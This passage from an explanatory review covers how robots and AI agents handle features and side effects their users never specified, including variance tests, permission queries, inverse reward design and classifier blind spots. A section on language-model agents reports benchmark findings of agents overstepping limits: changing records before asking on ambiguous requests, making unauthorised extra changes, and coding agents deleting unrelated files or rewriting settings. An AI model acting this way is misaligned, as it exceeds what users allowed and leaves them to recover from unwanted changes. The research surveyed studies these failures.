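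Both papers are about underspecified features. The researchers assume that the robot already has a list of candidate features and do not claim to find anything outside it. They largely achieve their aims. Their robots are also a good test case for missing features, because they are designed to look for what a person forgot to teach.

### Finding the feature a user neglected

A user who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup low every time but move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have had too much else to think about. If she paid it almost no attention, her demonstrations fit every possible weight on distance from the laptop equally well, so the robot has to ask her whether that distance matters.

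To decide what to ask about, it calculates how much each feature varied across the demonstrations:

s² = Σ (xⱼ − x̄)² / (n − 1).

Here xⱼ is the feature's value in demonstration j, x̄ is the average value and n is the number of demonstrations. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup passes 15, 40, 22, 55 and 31 centimetres from the laptop, at heights of 10, 12, 11, 9 and 13 centimetres above the table. The variance is about 245 for the laptop distance and 2.5 for the height.

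These numbers mean little by themselves, since a room may simply leave more space around the laptop than above the table. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features. For each feature they record the variances that occur when a demonstrator attends to it and when she ignores it, and they fit a chi-squared distribution to each set. The robot can then score every possible set of neglected features:

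P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × Π P(sᵢ² | feature i neglected or attended to, according to the set).

Suppose the laptop variance is eight times as probable if the user neglected the laptop, and the height variance is five times as probable if she attended to height. If all four sets start out equally likely, the robot is 74% sure she neglected only the laptop. It gives a 15% probability that she neglected both features, 9% that she neglected neither and 2% that she neglected height alone. It tells her it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that in mind.

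The robot then learns from both batches of demonstrations. It assumes that she took little care over the laptop and a lot over everything else in the first batch, and the reverse in the second. In simulation, a robot with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones learned the true reward faster with this method than when it asked about features at random. The benefit was smaller when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

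### Twelve people and a real arm

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, it first performed the task as it had learned it, or it named the neglected feature. The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the paths the robot would choose, on a scale where the gap between the best and worst available paths is 1.

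When the robot named the feature, the reward rose by 0.021. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. The advantage of naming was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the improvement was small, and the comparison mixes two effects because the robot assumed in the naming condition alone that people were attending to one particular feature. When the researchers removed that assumption, the demonstrations from the naming condition lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as those from the other conditions. When they applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

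The gain therefore seems to come mostly from how the robot interprets the demonstrations, and less from better demonstrations. Naming a feature still contributes to this gain, because otherwise the robot has no good reason to assume that the user is attending to that feature. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in the demonstrations.

Participants who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four objectives and repeated them before each condition. A problem with a feature that nobody had mentioned would presumably be harder to spot. Even so, five people preferred watching the robot, five preferred hearing the feature named, and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching said it was easier to correct an existing path than to start from an abstract description.

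### Using the diagnosis to choose questions

Asking for new demonstrations gives more work to a user who has already struggled to show everything at once. Choosing between two paths is easier. The standard approach starts from the belief the robot formed from the demonstrations and picks questions by information gain. But if the user neglected a feature, such as the laptop, that belief may be wrong about it, and the robot wastes its first few questions correcting the error.

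Merker and colleagues therefore edit the belief before the first question. They approximate it with a Gaussian, which has a best guess for each weight and a precision that describes how sure the robot is of that guess. They then sort the features into three groups and treat each one differently:

| Group | Best guess for the weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
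| Neglected | Reset to 0 | Reset to 0, which makes the belief flat |
| Irrelevant to the task | Set to 0 | Set high, which pins the weight near 0 |

The variance test separates the first two groups, and a language model, GPT-5.2, picks out the third. It votes ten times on each feature. If most of the votes call the feature irrelevant, the robot pins its weight with precision

λ = c × τ,

where c is the share of votes for "irrelevant" and τ is the median precision of the well-taught features. Suppose τ is 20. A unanimous vote gives a precision of 20, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the weight. A six-to-four vote gives a precision of 12 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. A narrow majority therefore pins a feature nearly as firmly as a unanimous one.

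After these edits, most of the robot's uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the information-gain rule chooses questions about them without further instructions. The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes, the coffee task and one in which an arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at her.

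Pinning only the irrelevant features helped less than making all three edits, so much of the gain comes from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the neglected features. A robot that used the Gaussian approximation without the edits did worse than the standard method, so the approximation itself did not help. The edits can also do harm if the variance test flags a feature that the user had taught well, because the robot then discards a good weight and has to relearn it by asking.

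The researchers also tested the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, where it was supposed to avoid a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm still carried the knife much closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the edited version.

### Telling the user what to attend to

The October robot can also tell the user which features to focus on when she compares two paths. It then assumes that she has done so, by adding a care factor βᵢ to each feature in the choice formula:

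P(A) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢxᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σ βᵢwᵢxᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢxᵢ(B))].

The factor is positive for the features it named and zero for every other feature on the list.

Asking the user to consider only one feature can prevent the misattribution that affected the coffee robot. In the confounded laptop question, the user chose the path near the laptop because the other one came too close to her, and the robot inferred that she liked coffee near laptops. If she had considered only the laptop, she would have chosen the path far from it, and the robot would have learned that she wanted coffee kept away from laptops. This works even if the robot doesn't represent distance to her, but she has to follow the instruction. One participant in the October study said they preferred to balance the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the named one. If a user keeps considering how close the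 path comes to her, the robot still attributes her whole answer to the laptop.

Focusing on one feature can also distort the weights of the others. In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, robots that gave these instructions improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The squares of all the weights can add up to at most 1, so once they reach that limit, one weight can grow only if others shrink. Suppose four features matter equally and each has a true weight of 0.5. If repeated answers about the laptop push its weight to 0.9, the other three can average only about 0.25. The robot then gives too much weight to avoiding the laptop and too little to the other three features, and the answers contain no information it could use to correct this.

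Something similar may have happened to the people in the May study. When the robot named distance to the person, participants' average distances from the laptop were 3.36 times as spread out as when it gave no guidance. The spread was 1.85 times as large for the tilt of the cup and 1.51 times as large for its height. These figures measure differences between participants, so they do not prove that any individual became less careful. But they fit the researchers' explanation that people relaxed about the features the robot had not named, even though they knew those features mattered.

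People also disagreed about what the robot was asking for. When the robot named distance to the person, the spread in that distance rose to 0.099, from 0.022 without guidance, though average distances barely changed. Some participants thought they should show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as they could. The researchers suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the name of the feature.

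In the October study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task, with and without the edited belief and with and without an instruction about what to focus on. The edited belief and the instruction each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The instruction also made questions easier to answer and reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly change how well people felt the questions covered what was important in the task (p = 0.113).

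In both studies, the researchers told participants the four objectives: keep the mug upright, near the table, away from the laptop or other electronics, and away from people. They also told the robot which feature it had neglected instead of letting it identify the feature itself. In the October study, the flawed demonstrations also came from a simulated user. These choices make sense for isolating the effect of a question's form, but they leave the variance test and the language model's pruning untested with real users. Participants also had no reason to want anything that wasn't on the list, and if someone had cared about another feature anyway, the scoring would have counted it as a mistake.

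### A language model that shortens the list

The robot shortens its list before looking for neglected features because the number of possible sets to score grows quickly, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight, and because a user will lose patience if asked about every minor feature. In both papers, GPT-5.2 receives a description of the task and the full list, then labels each feature 1 or 0. Under the prompt, it must answer 1 only if a typical person would expect that ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 if the feature's relevance is unclear. The May method then removes features labeled 0 from the variance test, while the October method keeps their weights near zero.

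In the coffee scene, the features to prune were the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, all of which the simulated user gave zero weight. The scene tests whether pruning removes distractions, but not how often it removes a feature that a particular user cares about. Suppose the coffee has milk in it and the bowl holds soup for a guest with a milk allergy. The user would care a lot about the distance to the bowl, though a typical person would not. The robot can measure that distance, but once the May method has pruned it, it becomes an unraised feature and the robot never asks about it. Taking ten votes does little to prevent this, because they all come from the same model's idea of what is typical.

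*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same MIT laboratory, reports that GPT-4o made the wrong pruning decision in 4 of 105 trials. The trials used simple grid worlds, and GPT-4o had a user's correction to guide it, such as a warning about the stove. The researchers also tested a method in which GPT-4o writes an exhaustive list and then prunes it. This method scored a perfect 1.00 when the robot only needed to drop a feature, but 0.43 when it needed to add one and drop another. They warn that the model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

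In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o decided which of the 19 numbers describing a scene were relevant to an instruction. It kept all of the relevant numbers when the instruction was clear, but only 91% when it was ambiguous, such as "Stay away" with no object. Having another model clarify the instruction first removed many irrelevant numbers, but still kept only 88% of the relevant ones. The prompts in the two Merker papers describe the scene and the task but include nothing from the individual user. Peng and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with a user who says only "throw away the can" but also wants the robot to avoid electronics. Nothing in that sentence indicates that a laptop is relevant, so a model that selects features from it alone may drop the laptop.

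Hwang and colleagues also compared two ways of using the model's decisions about which numbers were irrelevant. Deleting those numbers worked poorly, probably because some of them were relevant. Penalising the robot for relying on them worked much better, since the demonstrations could still override a mistake. By analogy, the pinned weights in Merker's October paper should be safer than the removal in the May paper, although neither paper compares the two. Pinning is no longer safer when the robot tells the user what to focus on, because her answers then count as evidence about the named features only and cannot correct a weight that the language model wrongly pinned.

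The instruction to answer 0 when in doubt also makes the more serious kind of mistake more likely. A needless question takes a few seconds of the user's time, whereas a wrongly dropped feature may never come up again. Milli and colleagues advise the opposite, erring toward extra features. A stricter filter does protect users from long series of questions, and it limits the accidental correlations that Tien and colleagues found with irrelevant inputs. The May paper proposes a possible compromise, in which the robot first names the features it is uncertain about and asks whether they matter, then requests demonstrations only for those that do. The researchers suggest this for features that have survived pruning, but if the robot also asked about features on which the language model's votes were split, the user could overrule the model.

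### When the feature was never on the list

The prompt for the coffee scene describes the cup as "at risk of slipping". The feature list includes the cup's tilt, its height and its distance from various objects, but nothing about how fast or how jerkily the arm moves. GPT-5.2 would very likely mention speed if someone asked what was missing. But its task is only to judge whether each listed feature belongs, so it can remove features but not add them.

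Suppose a user cares about speed, but speed is not on the list. The May robot calculates no variance for it and so cannot flag it as neglected. The October robot has no weight for it, so speed cannot add to any question's information gain. The user cannot easily bring up speed herself either, because the October interface only lets her replay the two paths and pick one.

A missing feature can also make the robot misjudge how well the user has taught the listed features. Suppose that distance to people is not on the list, and a user always steers the cup around a colleague. If he sits somewhere different each time, the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely and the robot asks about the laptop. If he always sits just behind the laptop, that distance hardly varies and the robot concludes that she has taught the laptop feature well. The October method then keeps the weight it learned for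 the laptop, along with its confidence in that weight, and asks about something else. The researchers acknowledge the related weakness that their test treats the variances of different features as independent, although features are often correlated.

Telling the user what to focus on may make a missing feature harder to detect. If she weighs everything she cares about, some of her answers will contradict every hypothesis the robot has. A robot that also estimates how well its hypotheses fit could treat this as a sign that something is missing. If she considers only the laptop, her answers will be consistent. The robot then learns her preferences about the laptop more accurately but loses evidence that its list is incomplete.

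A listed feature may also fail to measure what its name suggests. In the kitchen with the knife, the "stove" feature is the distance to the centre of the cooktop. Merker and colleagues note that the gripper can pass close to the stove's edge and still be scored as fairly far away. A user asked to focus on the stove will probably look at the edge. Distance to the edge is a missing feature, even though the robot has asked about the stove by name.

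The researchers suggest improving the October method by having the robot revise its three groups as answers arrive and widen the user's focus once it has learned about the neglected features. Both changes would help it recover from a wrong diagnosis, but neither would add features to the list. The May paper also suggests letting users respond in natural language, which could introduce features that aren't on the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a robot that adds features from typed corrections, but the user must see the robot make a mistake before she knows what to type.

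## Asking about side effects the instruction did not mention

A user who types a correction has already seen the robot make a mistake, and some mistakes are permanent. Suppose she tells a household robot to clean the floors. The robot leaves the back door open because that lets it move around faster, and her cat escapes. Researchers call this a negative side effect, an unwanted change that a robot causes while doing its task. She could have told the robot to keep the door shut, but few people think to mention that when they ask for the floors to be cleaned.

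*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that asks about such changes in advance. It sorts the features of its surroundings, such as the state of each door and rug, into free ones that it may change, locked ones that it may not, and unknown ones that the user has not mentioned. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user answers. The coffee robot instead treated anything outside its weighted sum as harmless.

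### Choosing which permissions to ask for

A robot that changes nothing without permission will often be slow, and asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the robot work out which permissions could improve its plan. In a simplified example based on one of theirs, a robot has to turn off a switch at the far end of a flat and does not know whether it may dirty any of the three rugs on the way.

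| Route | Rugs it crosses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hall and study | 10 seconds |
| B | Hall | 11 seconds |
| C | Kitchen | 20 seconds |
| D | None | 30 seconds |

The robot first plans as if it could cross any rug. The fastest route, A, crosses the hall and study rugs, so the robot adds them to its list of relevant features. It then plans again with the hall rug ruled out and gets route C, which crosses the kitchen rug, so it adds that rug too. Ruling out the study rug gives B, and ruling out the hall and kitchen rugs together gives D. The other four of the eight possible combinations need no new planning. Ruling out the kitchen rug alone, for example, changes nothing, because route A does not cross it.

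A vase that none of these routes would disturb never goes on the list. A robot that asked questions only to reduce its uncertainty might still ask about the vase, even though the answer could not change what the robot does.

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user once and ask about two rugs. Write Q for the rugs it asks about, C for the rugs that she would really let it cross, and u(Q, C) for the value of the best plan it can safely follow after her answer. The maximum regret of a question is

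MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum is over every set C and every other question Q′ about the same number of features. It measures how much worse off the robot could be than if it had asked something else. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

| Rugs in the question | Worst case: rugs it may really cross | Route it takes | Route after a better question | Regret |
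|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and study | Kitchen only | D, 30 seconds | C, 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Hall and kitchen | Hall and study | B, 11 seconds | A, 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Study and kitchen | Hall and study | D, 30 seconds | A, 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

The best question is about the hall and kitchen rugs. A greedy robot would look at the fastest route and ask about the hall and study rugs instead, and could then take ten seconds longer than necessary.

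Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. The greedy method did nearly as well when the question covered only a few carpets, but fell behind as the number grew. Once the question covered nearly all the carpets, even a random choice was good. A robot that approximates the search may waste a question, but it is no less safe, because it still acts only on permissions the user has given.

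### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it has a permitted plan or can prove that none exists. If none exists, it tells her that it cannot do the task safely. It starts with a probability that she will allow each change and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

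Suppose two routes lead to the switch. Both go through a closed door, then one crosses the hall rug and the other the study rug. The user will let the robot open the door with probability 0.5 and cross each rug with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about the door first, a "no" rules out both routes. After a "yes", it asks about one rug and, if she refuses, about the other. It asks 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average. A robot that asks about the rugs first, because she is more likely to agree, asks 2.24.

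To find the better order, the robot gives each feature a score:

score = P(yes) × (share of barriers removed) + P(no) × (share of routes closed).

A barrier is a minimal set of features that would block every route if the user refused all of them. Here the door is one barrier and the two rugs together are another. The door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each rug scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

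In simulations with up to 14 carpets, the robot asked nearly as few questions using this score as it did using the optimal strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question with 14 carpets. The score can work less well when the probabilities differ widely between features. If they are 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for each rug, the door still scores highest, and the robot asks 2.71 questions on average. With a slower method that also estimates whether any safe plan is likely to exist, the robot starts with the rugs and asks 2.09.

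### How far permission reaches

A robot of this kind can ask about an effect that nobody has mentioned, even if it does not know why the effect matters. It may have no representation of the cat, but if it can represent an open door, it can ask whether it may leave the door open. The user knows about the cat and can refuse, and she only has to recognise the problem when asked instead of recalling it unprompted.

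The robot protects only the features in its state description. Zhang and colleagues assume a set of features "given to the robot and understood by the human". Suppose the robot's motor is loud and a baby is asleep next door. If the robot has no variable for noise, none of its plans appears to affect noise. Treating unknown features as locked does not help, because noise is not on the robot's list of unknown features.

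The robot must also correctly predict what its actions will change, and both papers assume that it has a complete model of these effects. They also assume that permission to change one feature does not depend on the state of another, though a user might accept open inner doors only while the front door is shut. The 2018 paper discusses such conditions, but they greatly increase the number of combinations the robot has to consider.

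### Avoiding lava without asking about it

A robot can sometimes avoid an unforeseen side effect without asking anyone. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards fast travel and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

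Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. Their robot knows which environment she had in mind and assumes that her reward produces good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × [true reward earned in training by following the written reward]).

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Since the training environment has no lava, a true reward that strongly penalises lava and one that ignores it explain her written reward equally well, so her written reward gives no information about lava. This robot can represent a penalty for lava, unlike the coffee robot, which had no weight for distance to the person. It stays unsure how large the penalty is.

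A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava can still drive through it. Suppose crossing one lava cell is equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or +5, and going round is worth −2. The average value of crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from its belief, so it values the lava cell at −5 and goes round.

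The worst case depends on the baseline the robot compares each plan with. Adding a constant to every option's features does not affect a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can change the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case. The researchers got the best results when the robot compared each plan with the average features of its behaviour in training, which in effect made familiar terrain the neutral choice.

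In the simplest tests, the robot had an indicator for lava even though Alice had not used it. The harder tests removed the indicator and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each cell. Alice's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements, fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target cells. The robot still avoided lava. Many settings of the 50 weights give similar rewards for familiar terrain but different rewards for measurements typical of lava, and some give lava a very low reward. The robot did not need a name or a separate feature for lava, as long as lava's measurements differed from those of familiar ground.

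All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. The robot's measurements contained information that could have warned it, but the labels did not preserve that information. According to the paper, the true reward could lie outside the robot's hypothesis space even without a classifier. If the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably could not express what Alice wants.

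Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. A question could distinguish the two, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) is a later attempt to combine such questions with cautious planning. Caution is most useful when the robot has a familiar alternative that is nearly as good. If every route crosses lava, planning for the worst case does not help the robot decide what to do.

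### Learning about effects the model leaves out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) considers robots that do not know in advance what their side effects might be. In its main example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly. The robot's designers did not think about rugs, so it dirties a rug by pushing the box over it.

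In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the robot learns a separate penalty for side effects from feedback. It then minimises this penalty without worsening the main task by more than a set amount, called slack. If the fastest route takes 20 seconds and the slack is 5, the robot may take a 24-second route around the rug but not a 40-second one. When it cannot avoid the rug within that limit, it causes as little damage as it can and finishes the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 2020 robot would stop. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, where the user would often prefer that the robot finish.

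In one version, the robot picks situations and actions at random and asks whether each action is acceptable. A question such as "May I push the box here?" names no feature, but the user can recognise the problem from the specific case. The robot could therefore receive an answer about the rug without having considered rugs. In simulation, 500 such questions greatly reduced the damage when the simulated user disapproved of every side effect. Corrections during the task needed fewer examples but required someone to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not always minimise the damage, partly because they taught the robot nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

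The robot needs the right features to generalise from these answers. The researchers first predicted the penalty from whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on. The robot learned less well when they removed the surface type. Suppose the rug covers a fifth of the floor, the penalty for dirtying it is 10, and the robot asks about pushing in places chosen at random. The user objects a fifth of the time, so a robot that doesn't represent surface type learns an average penalty of 2 for pushing anywhere. It cannot tell which route to avoid, even though it asked about pushing on the rug and received correct answers.

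The user now accepts some actions and rejects others that look identical to the robot. A robot could treat such contradictions as a sign of a missing feature, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot asks for feature traces when it cannot explain a push. The method in this paper instead averages the conflicting responses, which hides the contradiction.

Saisubramanian and colleagues propose a workaround that doesn't require the robot to learn anything. The user watches what the robot does and changes the room, for example by covering the rug with a protective sheet. A simulated user who had seen at most five of the robot's runs could choose, from 24 possible changes, one that prevented the damage without altering the robot's plan. This works even if the robot can never represent a rug, but the user has to notice the damage and be willing to rearrange the room.

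### Agents that can describe the side effect

Language-model agents that handle people's email, calendars and files can describe almost any side effect. If such an agent never asks about one, it can usually represent that feature but hasn't raised it. Many of these agents are good at their tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 workplace tasks, and the strongest model failed only one task in forty.

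*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures what agents change besides what the user asked for. It covers 201 office tasks, each with a list of permitted changes, and counts any other change as a violation, apart from minor bookkeeping. This standard is close to Zhang and colleagues' rule that unknown features are locked. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two of her messages have that subject, so the safe response is to ask which one to forward.

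All 11 models had instructions to ask a short clarifying question if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, they changed something before asking. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. It was 10.6% when the target was largely isolated and 76.1% when it belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring series of meetings. The models had all the relevant records in front of them, so they probably often failed to notice the ambiguity or chose to guess.

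Agents also made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs on unambiguous tasks. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage also comments on an internal ticket about it. A user might welcome some of these extra changes, since the benchmark measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it was harmful. But a test that checked only whether the task was done would miss them. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

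Coding agents can be less reliable at inferring the limits of a task than at following limits stated in the prompt. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless requests and found that they sometimes deleted unrelated files or rewrote settings the user had not mentioned. When the researchers removed the statement of what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this study, reports that agents in OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, took substantially fewer unrequested actions than agents in more permissive frameworks.

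An agent can sometimes find the missing constraint by looking instead of asking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover an unstated requirement by exploring. For instance, an agent told to "Delete old documents to free up space" should first check which files have backups. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. That figure probably understates how well the models would do on ordinary requests, because the researchers discarded scenarios that every frontier model they tried had passed. In the deletion example, the agent must also suspect that backups matter before it looks for them.

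### Warnings attached to the action

A designer can reduce this dependence by labelling actions in advance. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop where each tool is labelled with its effect. The label "destructive" covers anything the agent cannot take back, such as deleting data, sending an email or paying. The agent must propose a destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. It therefore asks even if it has no idea why the user might object, like the robot that asked about the door without knowing about the cat.

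Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on examples of this behaviour. Task success for one of them, Qwen3-4B, rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in the shop, whose tools it had not seen in training. The habit of asking transferred less well. By default the model did not see the labels, so it linked confirmation to particular tool names and asked much less often when the names changed. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear in new tasks, which takes a different kind of question from the one they had practised, confirming a destructive action.

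Labels are also too coarse for many side effects, so some systems try to predict the consequences of each specific action. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate a phone, and is designed to intervene before an unsafe action runs. Such a prediction can reveal an effect the instruction did not mention only if the predictor represents that effect. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that much of the benefit of imagining an action's outcomes comes from the agent restating what it already knows. It also warns that an agent that trusts an optimistic simulation may cause side effects by acting when the conditions for the action do not hold, and it recommends checking with the environment or a stronger model before acting.

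A stronger model may also miss the side effect. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested models on judging completed computer tasks, whose consequences were already visible. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of harmful side effects, and no other model tested exceeded 12.1% on side effects. The score required the exact type of mistake, so some judges may have noticed a problem but put it in the wrong category. Even so, a checker that classifies a side effect as a misunderstood instruction may lead the agent to ask the user what she meant instead of whether she minds the extra change.

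## Classifiers that are confident and wrong

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photos into cats and dogs. Most classifiers output a confidence, a number that estimates how likely the label is to be right. Researchers call an error at low confidence a known unknown and an error at high confidence an unknown unknown. A designer can catch known unknowns by having a person check the low-confidence cases, but this check misses unknown unknowns.

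The coffee robot's false certainty about the laptop is an error of this second kind. Such errors are easier to study in classifiers, because anyone can look at a photo and see whether it shows a dog. Researchers can therefore count how many confident errors each method of asking finds.

### Asking where the classifier is least sure

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Active learning reduces the labelling work by letting the classifier choose which examples people label. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose predicted label has the lowest confidence. If a classifier's confidence is 54% for one photo, 81% for a second and 97% for a third, the rule picks the first. Like information gain, uncertainty sampling chooses questions based on the system's own uncertainty.

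Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give an example in which uncertainty sampling fails. A classifier learns from photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Its inputs include nose shape and whiskers, but colour alone separates the training photos perfectly, so it learns to classify by colour. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence, say 97%. Uncertainty sampling reaches this photo only after every photo the classifier is less sure of, and by then the budget for labels has probably run out. The photos it selects first, perhaps of grey animals, mostly teach the classifier where to draw the line between dark and light.

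The classifier has the relevant features, but its training photos don't establish whether colour or nose shape matters, so both are underspecified features. A system that considered both explanations would be unsure about a white dog and would ask. This classifier learned to use only colour, so its confidence doesn't reflect the possibility that nose shape is what matters.

Current language models give similarly poor warning when they lack a definition. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions without the local definitions of their terms, and measured three warning signs: disagreement among ten answers, the spread of votes over the options, and low stated confidence. Each sign ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For common words with a new meaning, the best sign did so 56%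 of the time.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Suppose a company has built a classifier to keep its clients' adverts off web pages with hate speech, and wants to know which hateful pages the classifier misses. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost calculated how many pages reviewers would have to read if they checked at random. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, reviewers must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it let through. Those 20,000 would include about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pages the classifier is least sure about, finds errors faster, but Attenberg and colleagues object that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look".

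They instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to search the web for pages that would fool the classifier. A worker earned one cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, so an error at nearly 100% confidence paid far more than one near 50%. Trusted judges decided what each page contained.

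The game took several attempts to get right. At first, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a judge's verdict, so they could not tell how well they were playing. When the researchers added an immediate verdict from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the verdict was wrong. The researchers then split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, and could reject irrelevant pages immediately.

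Student interns checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across confidence levels. They found errors in 9% of pages for the hate-speech classifier and 16% for a second classifier that detected adult content. Among the pages that workers submitted, the rates were 27% and 25%. Workers saw the classifier's output before submitting and could drop pages it had classified correctly, so these rates do not show how much effort each method took to find errors.

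The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless, while the random sample contained mostly near misses. The errors workers found also formed patterns. A new model trained on some of them classified the others well but did poorly on the errors from the random sample. The workers had apparently discovered whole types of page that the classifier misclassified.

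*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a way to give workers more guidance. An algorithm learns simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions, and each worker tries to think of an example that contradicts one of them. For the pet classifier, a rule might be "if the animal is not black, it is a cat", and most people would quickly think of a white dog.

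### Letting an algorithm choose the cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method requires less work from people, who only label the examples that an algorithm selects. The algorithm doesn't need access to the classifier's workings or training data. It selects only from inputs that the classifier assigned to one important category, such as "cat", with a confidence of at least 65%.

First, the algorithm divides these inputs into groups that a short description can pick out, such as "white, with floppy ears". It starts from a long list of candidate descriptions and repeatedly chooses the one with the highest ratio of

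(inputs not yet in a group that it covers) / (cost of the description).

A description scores better if it is short and if the inputs it covers resemble each other and differ from the rest, both in their features and in the classifier's confidence. The aim is to concentrate confident errors in a few groups.

The algorithm then has to decide which group to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and does not know which pays best. She has to balance playing the machine that has paid well so far against trying others that she knows little about. Leaving out the cost of labelling, the algorithm scores each group as

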